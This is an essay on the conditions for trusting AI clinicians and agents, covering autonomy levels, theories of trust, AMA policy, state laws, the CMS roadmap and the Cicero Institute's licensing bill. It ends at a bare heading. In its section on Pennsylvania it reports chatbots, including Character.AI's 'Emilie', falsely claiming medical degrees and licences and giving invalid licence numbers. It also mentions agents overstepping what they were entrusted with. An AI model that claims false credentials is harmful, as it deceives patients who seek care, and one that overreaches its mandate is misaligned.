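# What trust in AI clinicians and autonomous agents would require

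## What it means to trust an AI system with a professional role

An AI clinician is an AI system that performs clinical acts that would otherwise legally require a licensed professional. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Both raise the question of when it is reasonable to hand over something important and stop watching, which people have long had to settle for doctors, pilots and accountants. Medicine has gone furthest in writing rules and running trials to address that question for AI.

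Renewing a prescription is one of the simplest tasks an AI clinician might be trusted with. Suppose a 60-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for four years, and her last refill has run out. Someone with the authority to prescribe must decide whether she gets more, and the answer is usually yes. But lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels in a patient whose kidneys are failing, and it interacts with medicines she may have started since, so a careful prescriber checks recent blood tests and blood-pressure readings before signing.

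Software can enter this routine at several points. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a November viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposed five levels of clinical autonomy. The level names below come from that paper, and the renewal is an illustration.

| Level | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows her readings, blood tests and refill dates | Decides and writes the prescription |
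| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends renewal at the same dose, or warns that her potassium is high | Weighs the advice and writes the prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the complete order, ready to send | Reads the order and approves it for this patient |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the order if her case falls within set limits, and otherwise refers her to a doctor | Sets the limits beforehand and may check orders afterwards |
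| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs her treatment over months, changing drug, dose and tests as results come in | Oversees the arrangement as a whole |

### Where the levels divide

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on this scale. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2. At A1 the software produces advice, and a doctor who accepts it still has to write the order, which gives her a second chance to check the drug and dose. At A2 the software produces something a pharmacy can act on after a single approval, so Liu and Liu want that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

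Prior review ends at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. When an A3 system sends orders by itself, a person checks all or a sample of them only after they have taken effect. Prescribing pilots in Utah have begun to try this retrospective review. If the woman's kidneys are failing, she could swallow the tablets before anyone has checked the order. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of the field, also distinguishes drafting an order for approval from placing it, and adds that human oversight does most good before actions that are irreversible or have grave consequences. A renewal is a fairly mild case by that test, since someone can still ring the pharmacy.

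A level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, describe software that sorts chest x-rays. It issues finished reports on those it classes as normal, with no radiologist involved, and forwards the rest to a radiologist. On about 10,000 x-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, so it flagged nearly every x-ray it should have but also forwarded almost two thirds of the normal ones. The software seems to operate at A3 for the x-rays it reports alone and much closer to A1 for the others. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, recommend generally that systems act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support clinicians on the remainder.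 For an example in treatment, Rajiva Gupta, a physician writing in the Hindustan Times (*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*), points to UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

The levels record who holds formal authority, which can differ from who decides in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that advice has real influence, however modest its label, when clinicians routinely defer to it or when it settles whether a patient is eligible for an operation. Liu and Liu ask for a description of a system's influence on decisions, but that influence does not determine its level. A system can therefore be labelled A1 and still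 be close to the decision-maker in practice. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, suggest that this concern is justified.

The scale is also one proposal among several. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has its own scale. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026), a news release on work led by Ahmad Guni at Imperial College London, uses three levels (advisory, co-pilot and navigator) and places almost all clinical AI now in use on the first two. Nobody seems to have shown yet that independent raters would put the same system at the same level, and Liu and Liu list this among the things others must test. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a system might stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

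### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Suppose the software renews the prescription at A3 and the woman takes her tablets. She has relied on the software, since reliance means acting on a system's output, or letting it act, whatever one believes about it. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, gives the classic account of how trust differs from reliance. For Baier, trust also involves depending on the other's good will. The truster accepts that the other could harm her but does not expect it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one day they would have felt disappointed, hardly betrayed. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. After a poisoning at the local shop, people may keep buying food there because they have no choice, and count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

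In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who had joined an AI company wrote that one in three Americans now turn to chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct care, double the share of a year before, and that many of them are choosing between AI and nothing. People with no alternative may rely on a chatbot without trusting it, so their numbers are weak evidence of trust.

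Baier's account makes it doubtful that anyone can trust software, because no one has been able to establish that software has good will. A strict reader would say that patients can rely on the software but trust only the people behind it, and Baier does count firms among the parties that one can trust. Engineers use the word more broadly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, allow the thing trusted to be a machine or a person. Trust in either can be defined as willingness to depend on another party without checking each act, while exposed to harm if that party fails. This definition is close to the one that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote for the workplace in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*.

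Trustworthiness is the set of properties, in a system and in those behind it, that would justify trusting it. Mayer and colleagues divide the perceived grounds for trust into three factors. Ability is competence within a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these without the others. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but feel no attachment to a junior employee, or may be kind but not know whom in the company to call. Predictability can't replace these factors either, since staff who can predict that their boss will punish the bearer of bad news will keep it to themselves.

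For the renewal, ability is the easiest of the three to examine, because someone can compare the system's decisions with those of good doctors. Benevolence has to be looked for in the company. If a firm earns a fee for each renewal and nothing for a refusal, it has a reason to build software that approves renewals, and the patient cannot tell whether it has done so. Integrity depends on whether the system keeps to its stated limits and acts in ordinary use as it did under test. High accuracy on past cases does not fully establish either.

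### Trust that fits the system

People can also trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In medicine, overtrust may lead a patient to take a drug she should have stopped, and distrust may leave her without a drug she needs because her doctor would not use a tool that worked.

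People also need to calibrate their trust to each function of a system. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes one function from another. A patient might have good reason to trust a program to renew her lisinopril but no reason to trust it to assess a new pain in her chest. This distinction is harder to make with language models than it was with autopilots, because language models sound equally confident about both tasks. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), two of whose authors work at a health company, cites work in which both patients and clinicians overestimated confident, well-phrased output. It proposes basing trust instead on things that can be measured, such as whether a reviewer can trace a recommendation to its evidence and whether the system has defined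 limits on its actions. The proposal is a design and has not yet been shown to improve calibration.

### What stands behind a doctor

Most patients decide how much to trust a doctor by relying on institutions rather than studying her results. The sociologist Bernard Barber, whom Lee and See quote, separated two expectations: that a person will perform a role competently, and that she will put the other person's interests above her own. A doctor's training and licence support the first, and her professional duty of loyalty expresses the second. Medical boards that can suspend or revoke the licence back both expectations, as does malpractice insurance, which can compensate an injured patient.

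Software has these supports only in part. It has training of a sort, and language models pass medical examinations. But examiners test human candidates on a few skills and infer the rest from years of supervised work on wards, and they cannot make that inference about a program. Software's performance also carries over poorly from one setting to another. Glenn Cohen, a law professor, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that how a hospital implements medical AI is key to its performance, so results may differ greatly between hospitals.

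No general licence for software to practise medicine exists either. The closest equivalent is FDA review of medical devices, but Cohen says that the vast majority of medical AI is never reviewed by a federal regulator. The Los Angeles Times piece explains that FDA guidance of January 2026 leaves software outside device regulation when a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft for legislators, would create a licence with three classes, autonomy grades from L0 to L3 and a decision within 90 days of a complete application. It would also require a two-thirds vote of the new board for any rule that restricts what AI may do, which would make restrictions harder to add than to remove.

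Liu and Liu suggest something more modest, an "automation scope of practice", which records what a system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice defines which acts a nurse may perform. They pair it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

Loyalty and discipline are harder to reproduce in an AI system. A company can promise to put patients first while its managers answer to investors. It can correct a fault in every copy of a program overnight, which no medical board can do for doctors, but a fault can spread just as fast. The threat of suspension does not make a program more careful, so penalties have to fall on people and firms. Insurance is the easiest protection to reproduce, since the firm can buy it, but the firm's liability has to be settled first.

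Trusting an AI system with a professional role requires both verification and accountability. Verification means gathering and checking evidence, before and during use, that the system does what its makers claim. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, bear sanctions and compensate for harm. Either can exist without the other. A prescription-renewal system might have an excellent record over a million orders but leave a patient it injures with nobody to sue. A well-insured company might accept liability for a product that no outsider has ever tested. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* argues that examinations for AI show whether a system can perform like a physician, but not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly specify how to allocate accountability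 when AI-supported action contributes to harm.

### Digital doctors and digital persons

A "digital doctor" is an AI clinician in the sense above. A "digital person" is an AI agent whose role, in a hospital or elsewhere, gives it discretion. It might manage a clinic's referrals, pay a firm's suppliers or look after its servers. (Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, has used "digital people" to mean simulated human minds, which are a different subject.) In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses themselves distinguished between consulting a tool and delegating part of a workflow to a system that starts and coordinates the next steps. One physician expected such a system to "organize the entire workflow" behind the scenes.

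Discretion makes a professional role useful, but Baier saw that it also makes trust dangerous. Patients must let the surgeon judge what will put things right, and a surgeon who acts badly can pass the result off as an honest judgement. A subtler failure is to act with good will but go beyond what was entrusted, like Baier's babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. An AI agent with wide permissions can fail in either way, and giving it more discretion makes it harder to tell afterwards whether it has.

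There are four views in the debate over what would justify giving AI a professional role. The first is that a human professional must remain in charge, because patients need someone who can judge their case and answer for the decision. The second is that AI should be measured against the care people get now, which for many is a long wait or none, and accepted if it does better. The third is that AI should earn authority through evidence, one task at a time, and keep it only while it performs well. The American Medical Association's framework of October 2026, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reflects this third view. The fourth, held by people who worry more about agents than about prescriptions, is that even a long and clean record is not enough unless someone also knows how the system will behave in situations the record does not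 contain.

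## The view that a human professional must remain in charge

People who want a human professional to remain in charge can accept that AI may become better than doctors at diagnosing patients and choosing drugs. The strongest form of their view is that no level of performance would make an AI system fit to hold clinical authority, meaning the final say over a patient's treatment. On the autonomy scale, they would allow everything up to A2, where a person approves each order, but not A3.

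Defenders of the view often mix this claim with a more ordinary one. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He said no, but good trial results might change people's minds. The three arguments below, if they are sound, hold whatever the trial results.

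### Someone the patient can blame

A patient has to leave her doctor some discretion, which exposes her to his carelessness and self-interest as well as his honest mistakes. On this view, she can reasonably accept that risk because he has an obligation to her and knows it. If he fails her, she can demand an explanation and blame him if it is poor. An AI system cannot recognise an obligation or be at fault for ignoring one, so she can rely on it but cannot trust it in Baier's sense.

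In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley accepted that AI systems can be reliable and that patients can rely on them, but denied that they can be trustworthy. He argued that if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions, clinical relationships may be left with too little trust. Concluding that a human professional must remain in charge requires a further premise, that nobody should hold power over a patient's body unless the patient can trust them, not merely rely on them.

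Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021). They define trust as reliance with little monitoring or control, so trusting something doesn't require it to have any uniquely human quality. Their definition is useful for describing how a doctor comes to stop checking a program's predictions. But it doesn't really answer Hatherley, because he can accept their use of the word and still say that the patient has lost someone who owed her something.

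A better reply is that patients already depend on many things they cannot blame. The woman who takes lisinopril depends on the tablet and on the laboratory analyser that measures her potassium. An implanted defibrillator even acts on its own, detecting a dangerous heart rhythm and delivering a shock without anyone's approval. Hatherley's supporters can rightly say that a doctor chose the device for this patient and set its limits, but they then concede that a machine may act alone within limits that a person has set, which is the definition of A3.

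The argument from blame is also weak in the case it was meant to address, in which the AI is better than doctors. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 patients with some illness die under doctors' care and 3 in 1,000 die under the software's. A patient who chooses the software halves her risk of death but gives up having a person to blame. Some people would refuse that trade, perhaps for good reasons, but it is hard to see why anyone should forbid it to the rest. The argument gives patients a reason to want a human doctor available, but it doesn't justify keeping authority from an AI that outperforms doctors.

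### Whose values decide

Another argument starts from the fact that a treatment decision depends on the patient's values as well as the medical evidence. For example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat might be considering a blood thinner that, among 100 people like her, would cut the number of strokes in a year from 5 to 2 and raise the number of serious bleeds from 1 to 3. If she thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, preventing three strokes is worth six bleeds to her and the drug causes only two, so she should take it. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, the two extra bleeds are as bad as four strokes and the drug prevents only three, so she should decline. The benefit and harm are equal if she thinks a bleed is one and a half times as bad as a stroke.

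Better software can improve the estimates of 5, 2, 1 and 3, but no amount of medical data includes how much a bleed matters to her. Many patients don't know this about themselves at first. They work it out in conversation, often by hearing what life after a stroke is like and noticing how they react. Defenders of human authority say that this conversation requires a person who understands what is at stake for the patient. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes a similar claim, that AI can supply information and patterns while physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

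But the values in question belong to the patient. A doctor has no special authority over how much she minds a bleed, so the argument supports putting the patient in charge and doesn't settle who should help her. Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019), which discusses IBM's cancer-treatment adviser Watson for Oncology, warns that medicine slides back towards paternalism if designers fix the value judgements inside a system and hide them. It also argues that a system built to respond to each patient's own goals could help her think about what she wants. Researchers can measure which of these happens with a given product, and whether a hurried doctor does better.

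The argument from values therefore fails if an AI also outperforms doctors at this part of the work. It is still a fair objection to inferring from diagnostic accuracy alone that a system is ready to decide on treatment. It matters much less for some tasks, such as a routine lisinopril renewal, where there is little to weigh. The hardest cases are patients who cannot speak for themselves, such as an unconscious man whose children disagree about what he would have wanted. Somebody then has to decide for him on incomplete evidence, and should be accountable for the decision.

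### Someone the law can punish

The remaining argument is about enforcement. A doctor's duty of care can be enforced because the doctor has something to lose. As far as anyone knows, a program has nothing to lose, so a duty placed on it could not be enforced, and an injured patient would have no one to claim against. The duty therefore has to stay with someone the law can punish. Defenders add that this person should also make the decision, because it is unfair to punish people for choices they did not make, and the threat of punishment improves only the choices of those who face it.

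Most of this seems right, but the assumption that the someone must be a doctor is weak. A company can owe duties too, as hospitals and drug makers already do. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's briefing for telehealth companies, reports that in January 2026 the parties settled five lawsuits in which families alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. The settlements show that the families had someone to pursue, though they don't establish fault. The AMA seems to accept the principle that companies can owe duties. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it adopted policy in November 2026 that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should bear the liability when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

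Physicians reply that a company can pay for harm and still be a poor choice to hold authority, because its managers have to think about revenue. The AMA has long opposed corporate control of medicine and sharpened that policy in June 2026. Marta Van Beek, one of its trustees, said in Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* that medical decisions should stay with physicians "rather than corporate interests". The worry is serious, and the renewal firm that earns a fee for every approval is an example. But it applies equally to a company that employs human doctors and presses them to see more patients. This concern supports rules about who may own a clinic and how the clinic earns its money, and those rules could also cover AI firms.

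This is the only one of the three arguments that still holds if AI outperforms doctors. A system that injures half as many patients as doctors do still injures some, and its better record does not determine who must answer to them. But the argument supports only a narrower requirement, that an identifiable party with real control and enough money stand behind every decision the AI makes, and a doctor need not approve each one. Requiring approval can even weaken accountability if the doctor is there mainly to take the blame. A doctor who approves hundreds of orders an hour, for example, is easy to punish but has little control over the decisions. Holland & Knight warn that human review may protect nobody when it is nominal, comes too late or cannot change the recommendation.

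### What the AMA has adopted

The AMA, which convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, is the most prominent defender of physician authority in the United States. On 9 June 2026, its House of Delegates passed a resolution committing the AMA's leaders to seek laws that would require AI tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and with auditable data on their safety and efficacy (*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026). The proposal came from Texas, where the state medical association had already opposed AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, as it recounts in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

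"At the direction of the treating physician" plainly covers a doctor who reads and approves each order, but it might also cover one who sets the limits for an insulin-dosing program and then lets it run. The AMA's summary of the June policies is stricter, describing AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The delegates also opposed autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review when insurers decide what to cover, and asked for audits of insurers' tools whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly.

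The August framework, which the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society, takes a longer view. It lists five responsibilities that should stay with physicians however the technology develops:

- preserving trust through human connection
- exercising and promoting clinical judgment
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training new physicians well enough to judge without AI

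In its framework, the AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today and expects technology to take over some of the work. Under the heading of judgment, it says patients will continue to rely on physicians for accountability that technology alone cannot provide, which is close to the argument about punishment. The framework cites no studies for these claims, so it is better read as a statement of what the profession intends than as evidence that patients need this accountability.

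In November the AMA turned to licensing, and its article on the new policy is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The Cicero Institute had already published a model bill for licensing AI, which is cited in a resolution prepared for the AMA's June meeting. In its press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, the AMA describes a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine.

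A month earlier, in the framework that Kallur summarises, the AMA had said that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence". The two positions are compatible if a licence differs from permission to perform a particular function. Utah already makes this distinction. Its agreements with AI companies suspend enforcement of specified licensing rules but, as Holland & Knight point out, do not license the AI. AMA policy as a whole is therefore less absolute than the philosophical claim that no performance could ever be enough. It rules out giving AI the standing of a physician but leaves partly open what AI may do.

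Physicians earn their living from the work in dispute, and the AMA's August framework would have them help define which responsibilities stay physician-led. This conflict of interest does not refute any of the three arguments, but it is a reason to discount the AMA's unsupported assertions, including Whyte's remark to Axios that medicine is "an art". The other side has interests too. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA argued in August that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI. Its authors include the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

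### What state law forbids

Legislators have acted on part of this view, most firmly in mental health. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026 (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Therapy is a natural place to start because the relationship is part of the treatment and the argument from blame is most plausible there.

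Other laws deal with titles. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals. People who otherwise disagree in this debate could support a rule like that, because it targets deception and doesn't restrict an AI clinician that says plainly what it is. A ban on AI performing clinical functions goes further and would seem to exclude even an honest and effective system. California now has such a ban too, and it is about as close as a statute comes to the view that a human must remain in charge. AB 1979, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom, bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions and requires licensed providers to use their own professional judgment when AI informs care.

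Pennsylvania is testing whether an older law against practising medicine without a licence applies to chatbots. On 1 May 2026 its State Board of Medicine asked the Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, from engaging in unlicensed practice. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it said this was within its remit as a doctor. It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a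 Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The petition contains a single count, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or presenting themselves as authorised to practise it. The Board does not have to show that anybody was hurt, so Emilie's skill as a psychiatrist is irrelevant. The Board also names the company as the unlicensed practitioner, which supports the reply that the law can hold someone responsible even when software spoke to the patient.

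Character Technologies answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, so no user could reasonably rely on what they say. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* describes a New York bill that would weaken such a defence by preventing operators from escaping liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill passed the state Senate in May 2026. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, tested characters on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and all of them gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked. He had to write some of the doctors' character descriptions himself, so his test is better evidence of what the sites permit than of what a typical user meets.

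*AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reports that the Pennsylvania case was still pending on 18 August 2026, and Holland & Knight's briefing of 9 November mentions no ruling. If the Board wins because Emilie claimed a licence, the court may not need to decide whether a system that gives sound advice to the same patient without claiming a licence is practising medicine.

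## The view that AI need only be better than the care people now get

A law that keeps AI from treating patients protects them from its mistakes but leaves them with the care they have now, which for many people is a long wait or nothing. On the comparative view, regulators should judge an AI clinician against that care, faults included, and let it practise if patients would suffer less harm as a result.

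### The harm of waiting

Supporters point to the shortage of doctors. *The government wants AI doctors*, a blog post by Empirical Health, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, cites a 2023 study that found a primary care doctor with 2,500 patients would need 27 hours a day to give them all the recommended care. Another study it cites found no practising cardiologist in 46% of US counties. In 2024, 38% of Americans delayed or skipped care because of cost, and 42% of those who put it off said their condition got worse. Training a new doctor takes about a decade. These figures show that many people go without care, but they don't measure how many of them an AI could help.

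Even patients who reach a doctor face human error, since a tired doctor may miss a diagnosis or overlook a drug interaction. Supporters conclude that if AI must be nearly perfect before it is used, people will keep dying of the old problems while developers work on the last few errors. Those deaths are easy to overlook because a man who dies of untreated high blood pressure appears in no incident report, whereas a fatal dose ordered by an AI has a named victim and probably leads to a lawsuit. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, makes this argument: "Delaying solutions is a choice to maintain these harms."

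In its summary of the bill, the Cicero Institute adds that the real choice is between unregulated AI outside the health system and regulated AI within it. The argument has some merit, since many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms. But states can also act against the chatbots directly, as Pennsylvania is trying to do.

### A worked example

The strength of the argument depends on who would use the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the same illness. Doctors have time to treat 800 of them, and 1% of those patients suffer serious harm within a year. The other 200 get no treatment, and 10% of them suffer serious harm. An AI clinician could treat any number of patients, but 2% of its patients would suffer serious harm.

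| Arrangement | Harmed among the 800 | Harmed among the 200 | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors for 800, nothing for 200 | 8 | 20 | 28 (2.8%) |
| AI for everyone | 16 | 4 | 20 (2.0%) |
| Doctors for 800, AI for 200 | 8 | 4 | 12 (1.2%) |

Giving the AI to everyone causes less harm overall than today's care. But the 800 people who had doctors are worse off, and the improvement comes entirely from the 200 who had no care. Using the AI only for those 200 reduces harm further. A regulator who insisted that the AI match the doctors before it treated anyone would keep the total at 28. If developers needed three years to meet that standard, 48 more people would suffer serious harm than if the AI had treated the 200 from the start.

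How safe the AI must be therefore depends on whom it replaces. With these numbers, using it to treat only the 200 is an improvement if it harms fewer than 10% of its patients, and using it to treat everyone is an improvement if it harms fewer than 2.8%. Once the 200 have the AI, moving the doctors' patients to it as well helps only if it harms fewer than 1%.

Supporters can reply that doctors will still be working after their patients move to an AI. The Cicero Institute expects AI to take over routine diagnostics and screening so that doctors can concentrate on complex cases. This could bring the total below 12 if the AI handled its cases as well as a doctor would and somebody kept paying the doctors.

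### Medicare's roadmap

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the largest payer in American medicine, now uses the language of this view. CMS runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and on 13 November 2026 it released a roadmap for what the Trump administration calls clinical super intelligence. According to the National Law Review, CMS describes a "better than today" standard that recognises the flaws of the current system. CMS would start with low-risk uses and monitor systems after release. The National Law Review infers that CMS may support early adoption even where some risks remain.

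CMS also plans to work with the FDA on a "novel competency-based approach" to approving AI devices. The phrase suggests that a system would have to show it can do a clinical job, much as a trainee does. A national standard would replace state-by-state regulation, and federal approval might override state requirements that differ from the FDA's. Depending on how Congress or the agencies wrote it, the standard could override both California's ban and the state licences the Cicero Institute proposes.

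The payment plans could matter most, because they affect whom the AI replaces. CMS expects to pay for results in chronic and preventive care, let AI provide parts of Medicare's annual wellness visit, and encourage AI-led insurance plans. These plans would build partly on ACCESS, a ten-year programme that pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes. In September, CMS was already extending ACCESS to more chronic conditions (Landi, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, 2026). Empirical Health says that ACCESS payments, at $200 to $400, are too low for organisations that rely mainly on human labour. If so, the programme encourages companies to use AI for every patient they enrol, including those who already have a doctor. In the worked example, that would raise the number of people harmed from 12 towards 20.

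Guaranteed payment could speed up AI adoption and change how care is delivered, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but he thinks the later savings will justify this (Hughes, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, 2026).

CMS cites a study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of challenging cases, compared with about 20% for practising physicians. The gap is striking, but judging whether AI is "better than today" would require knowing how often ordinary patients, not just those with difficult diagnoses, come to harm under each kind of care. CMS also lists risks, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), uneven performance across patient populations, privacy and commercial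 conflicts of interest.

A comparative standard needs more measurement than most, because someone has to count the harm under present care as well as under AI. CMS plans transparent performance reporting and stronger monitoring of products in use, according to ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. But a speaker quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* said of the same standard that "we don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". These reports don't make clear how much evidence CMS would ask for, and the roadmap is not binding.

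### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute's bill is much more specific. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. It posted version 2.1 of the bill on 25 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes that version's provisions. Version 2.0, of 17 August, has the same main provisions and states them in full.

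The bill would license a company, defined as "a corporate or legal entity", rather than the software or a doctor. When the company's AI treated a patient who reasonably relied on it, the company would owe her a professional duty and she could sue it. The company would have to carry malpractice insurance and act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". Payers could not normally pay it for each service, which addresses the incentive problem at the firm that earns a fee for every prescription it renews. The company would also have to appoint a physician as medical director, but that role alone would not make the physician liable for what the AI does. At the highest autonomy grade, an AI could diagnose patients and prescribe any drug except controlled substances without a person supervising each case.

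To qualify, the AI must "meet or exceed the performance of a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. Courts use similar words in negligence cases to describe a careful practitioner, so this standard is probably higher than the average doctor on an average day, and certainly higher than no care. The AI in the worked example harms 2% of its patients and the doctors harm 1%, so it would fail, even for the 200 people who have no doctor. The institute bases its argument on the plight of people without care, but its benchmark doesn't measure whether they would be better off with the AI than with nothing.

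Each new licence is provisional for at least two years, although a company can apply to convert it early if it has clearly met the benchmarks. During this period the state may limit the area, the number of patients and the conditions treated, and may require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions. The limits on area and patient numbers do not apply to consenting patients whom a doctor certifies as having high need. The comparative argument fits some of these patients well, such as those who cannot see a clinician in reasonable time. But the category also includes anyone with several chronic conditions, who may already have a good doctor and has a lot to lose.

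The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide. It may add 30 days if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. The threat of a perjury charge should deter lies, but it would do little about an honest company that has misjudged its own product. Patients would meanwhile be relying on tests that the state had not finished reviewing.

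Once a company has its licence, most of the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. The bill presumes services authorised "unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". Any rule that materially restricts AI practice needs a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board appointed by the governor, so four members can block it. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of a licensed AI or punish a doctor for relying on one, though they would keep their authority over a doctor's independent conduct. Companies must also keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so that auditors can replay a decision. But the bill exempts inaccessible components from other suppliers, including general-purpose language models, so the copies could lack the part that makes the decision.

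The remaining major provision caps damages for pain and other non-economic losses during the provisional period, when people know least about the system. Patients could still recover their full medical costs and lost earnings, and the cap would not apply if the company had been grossly negligent, reckless or wilful.

Bihorac points out that the bill says it is not meant to protect the economic interests of the health professions, yet its damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions clearly serve those of AI companies. The Cicero Institute's earlier memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, promised legal certainty for investors and a way for startups to avoid waiting years for federal clearance. The institute's claims about safety deserve the same skepticism as the AMA's claims about physicians.

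### Idaho and Iowa

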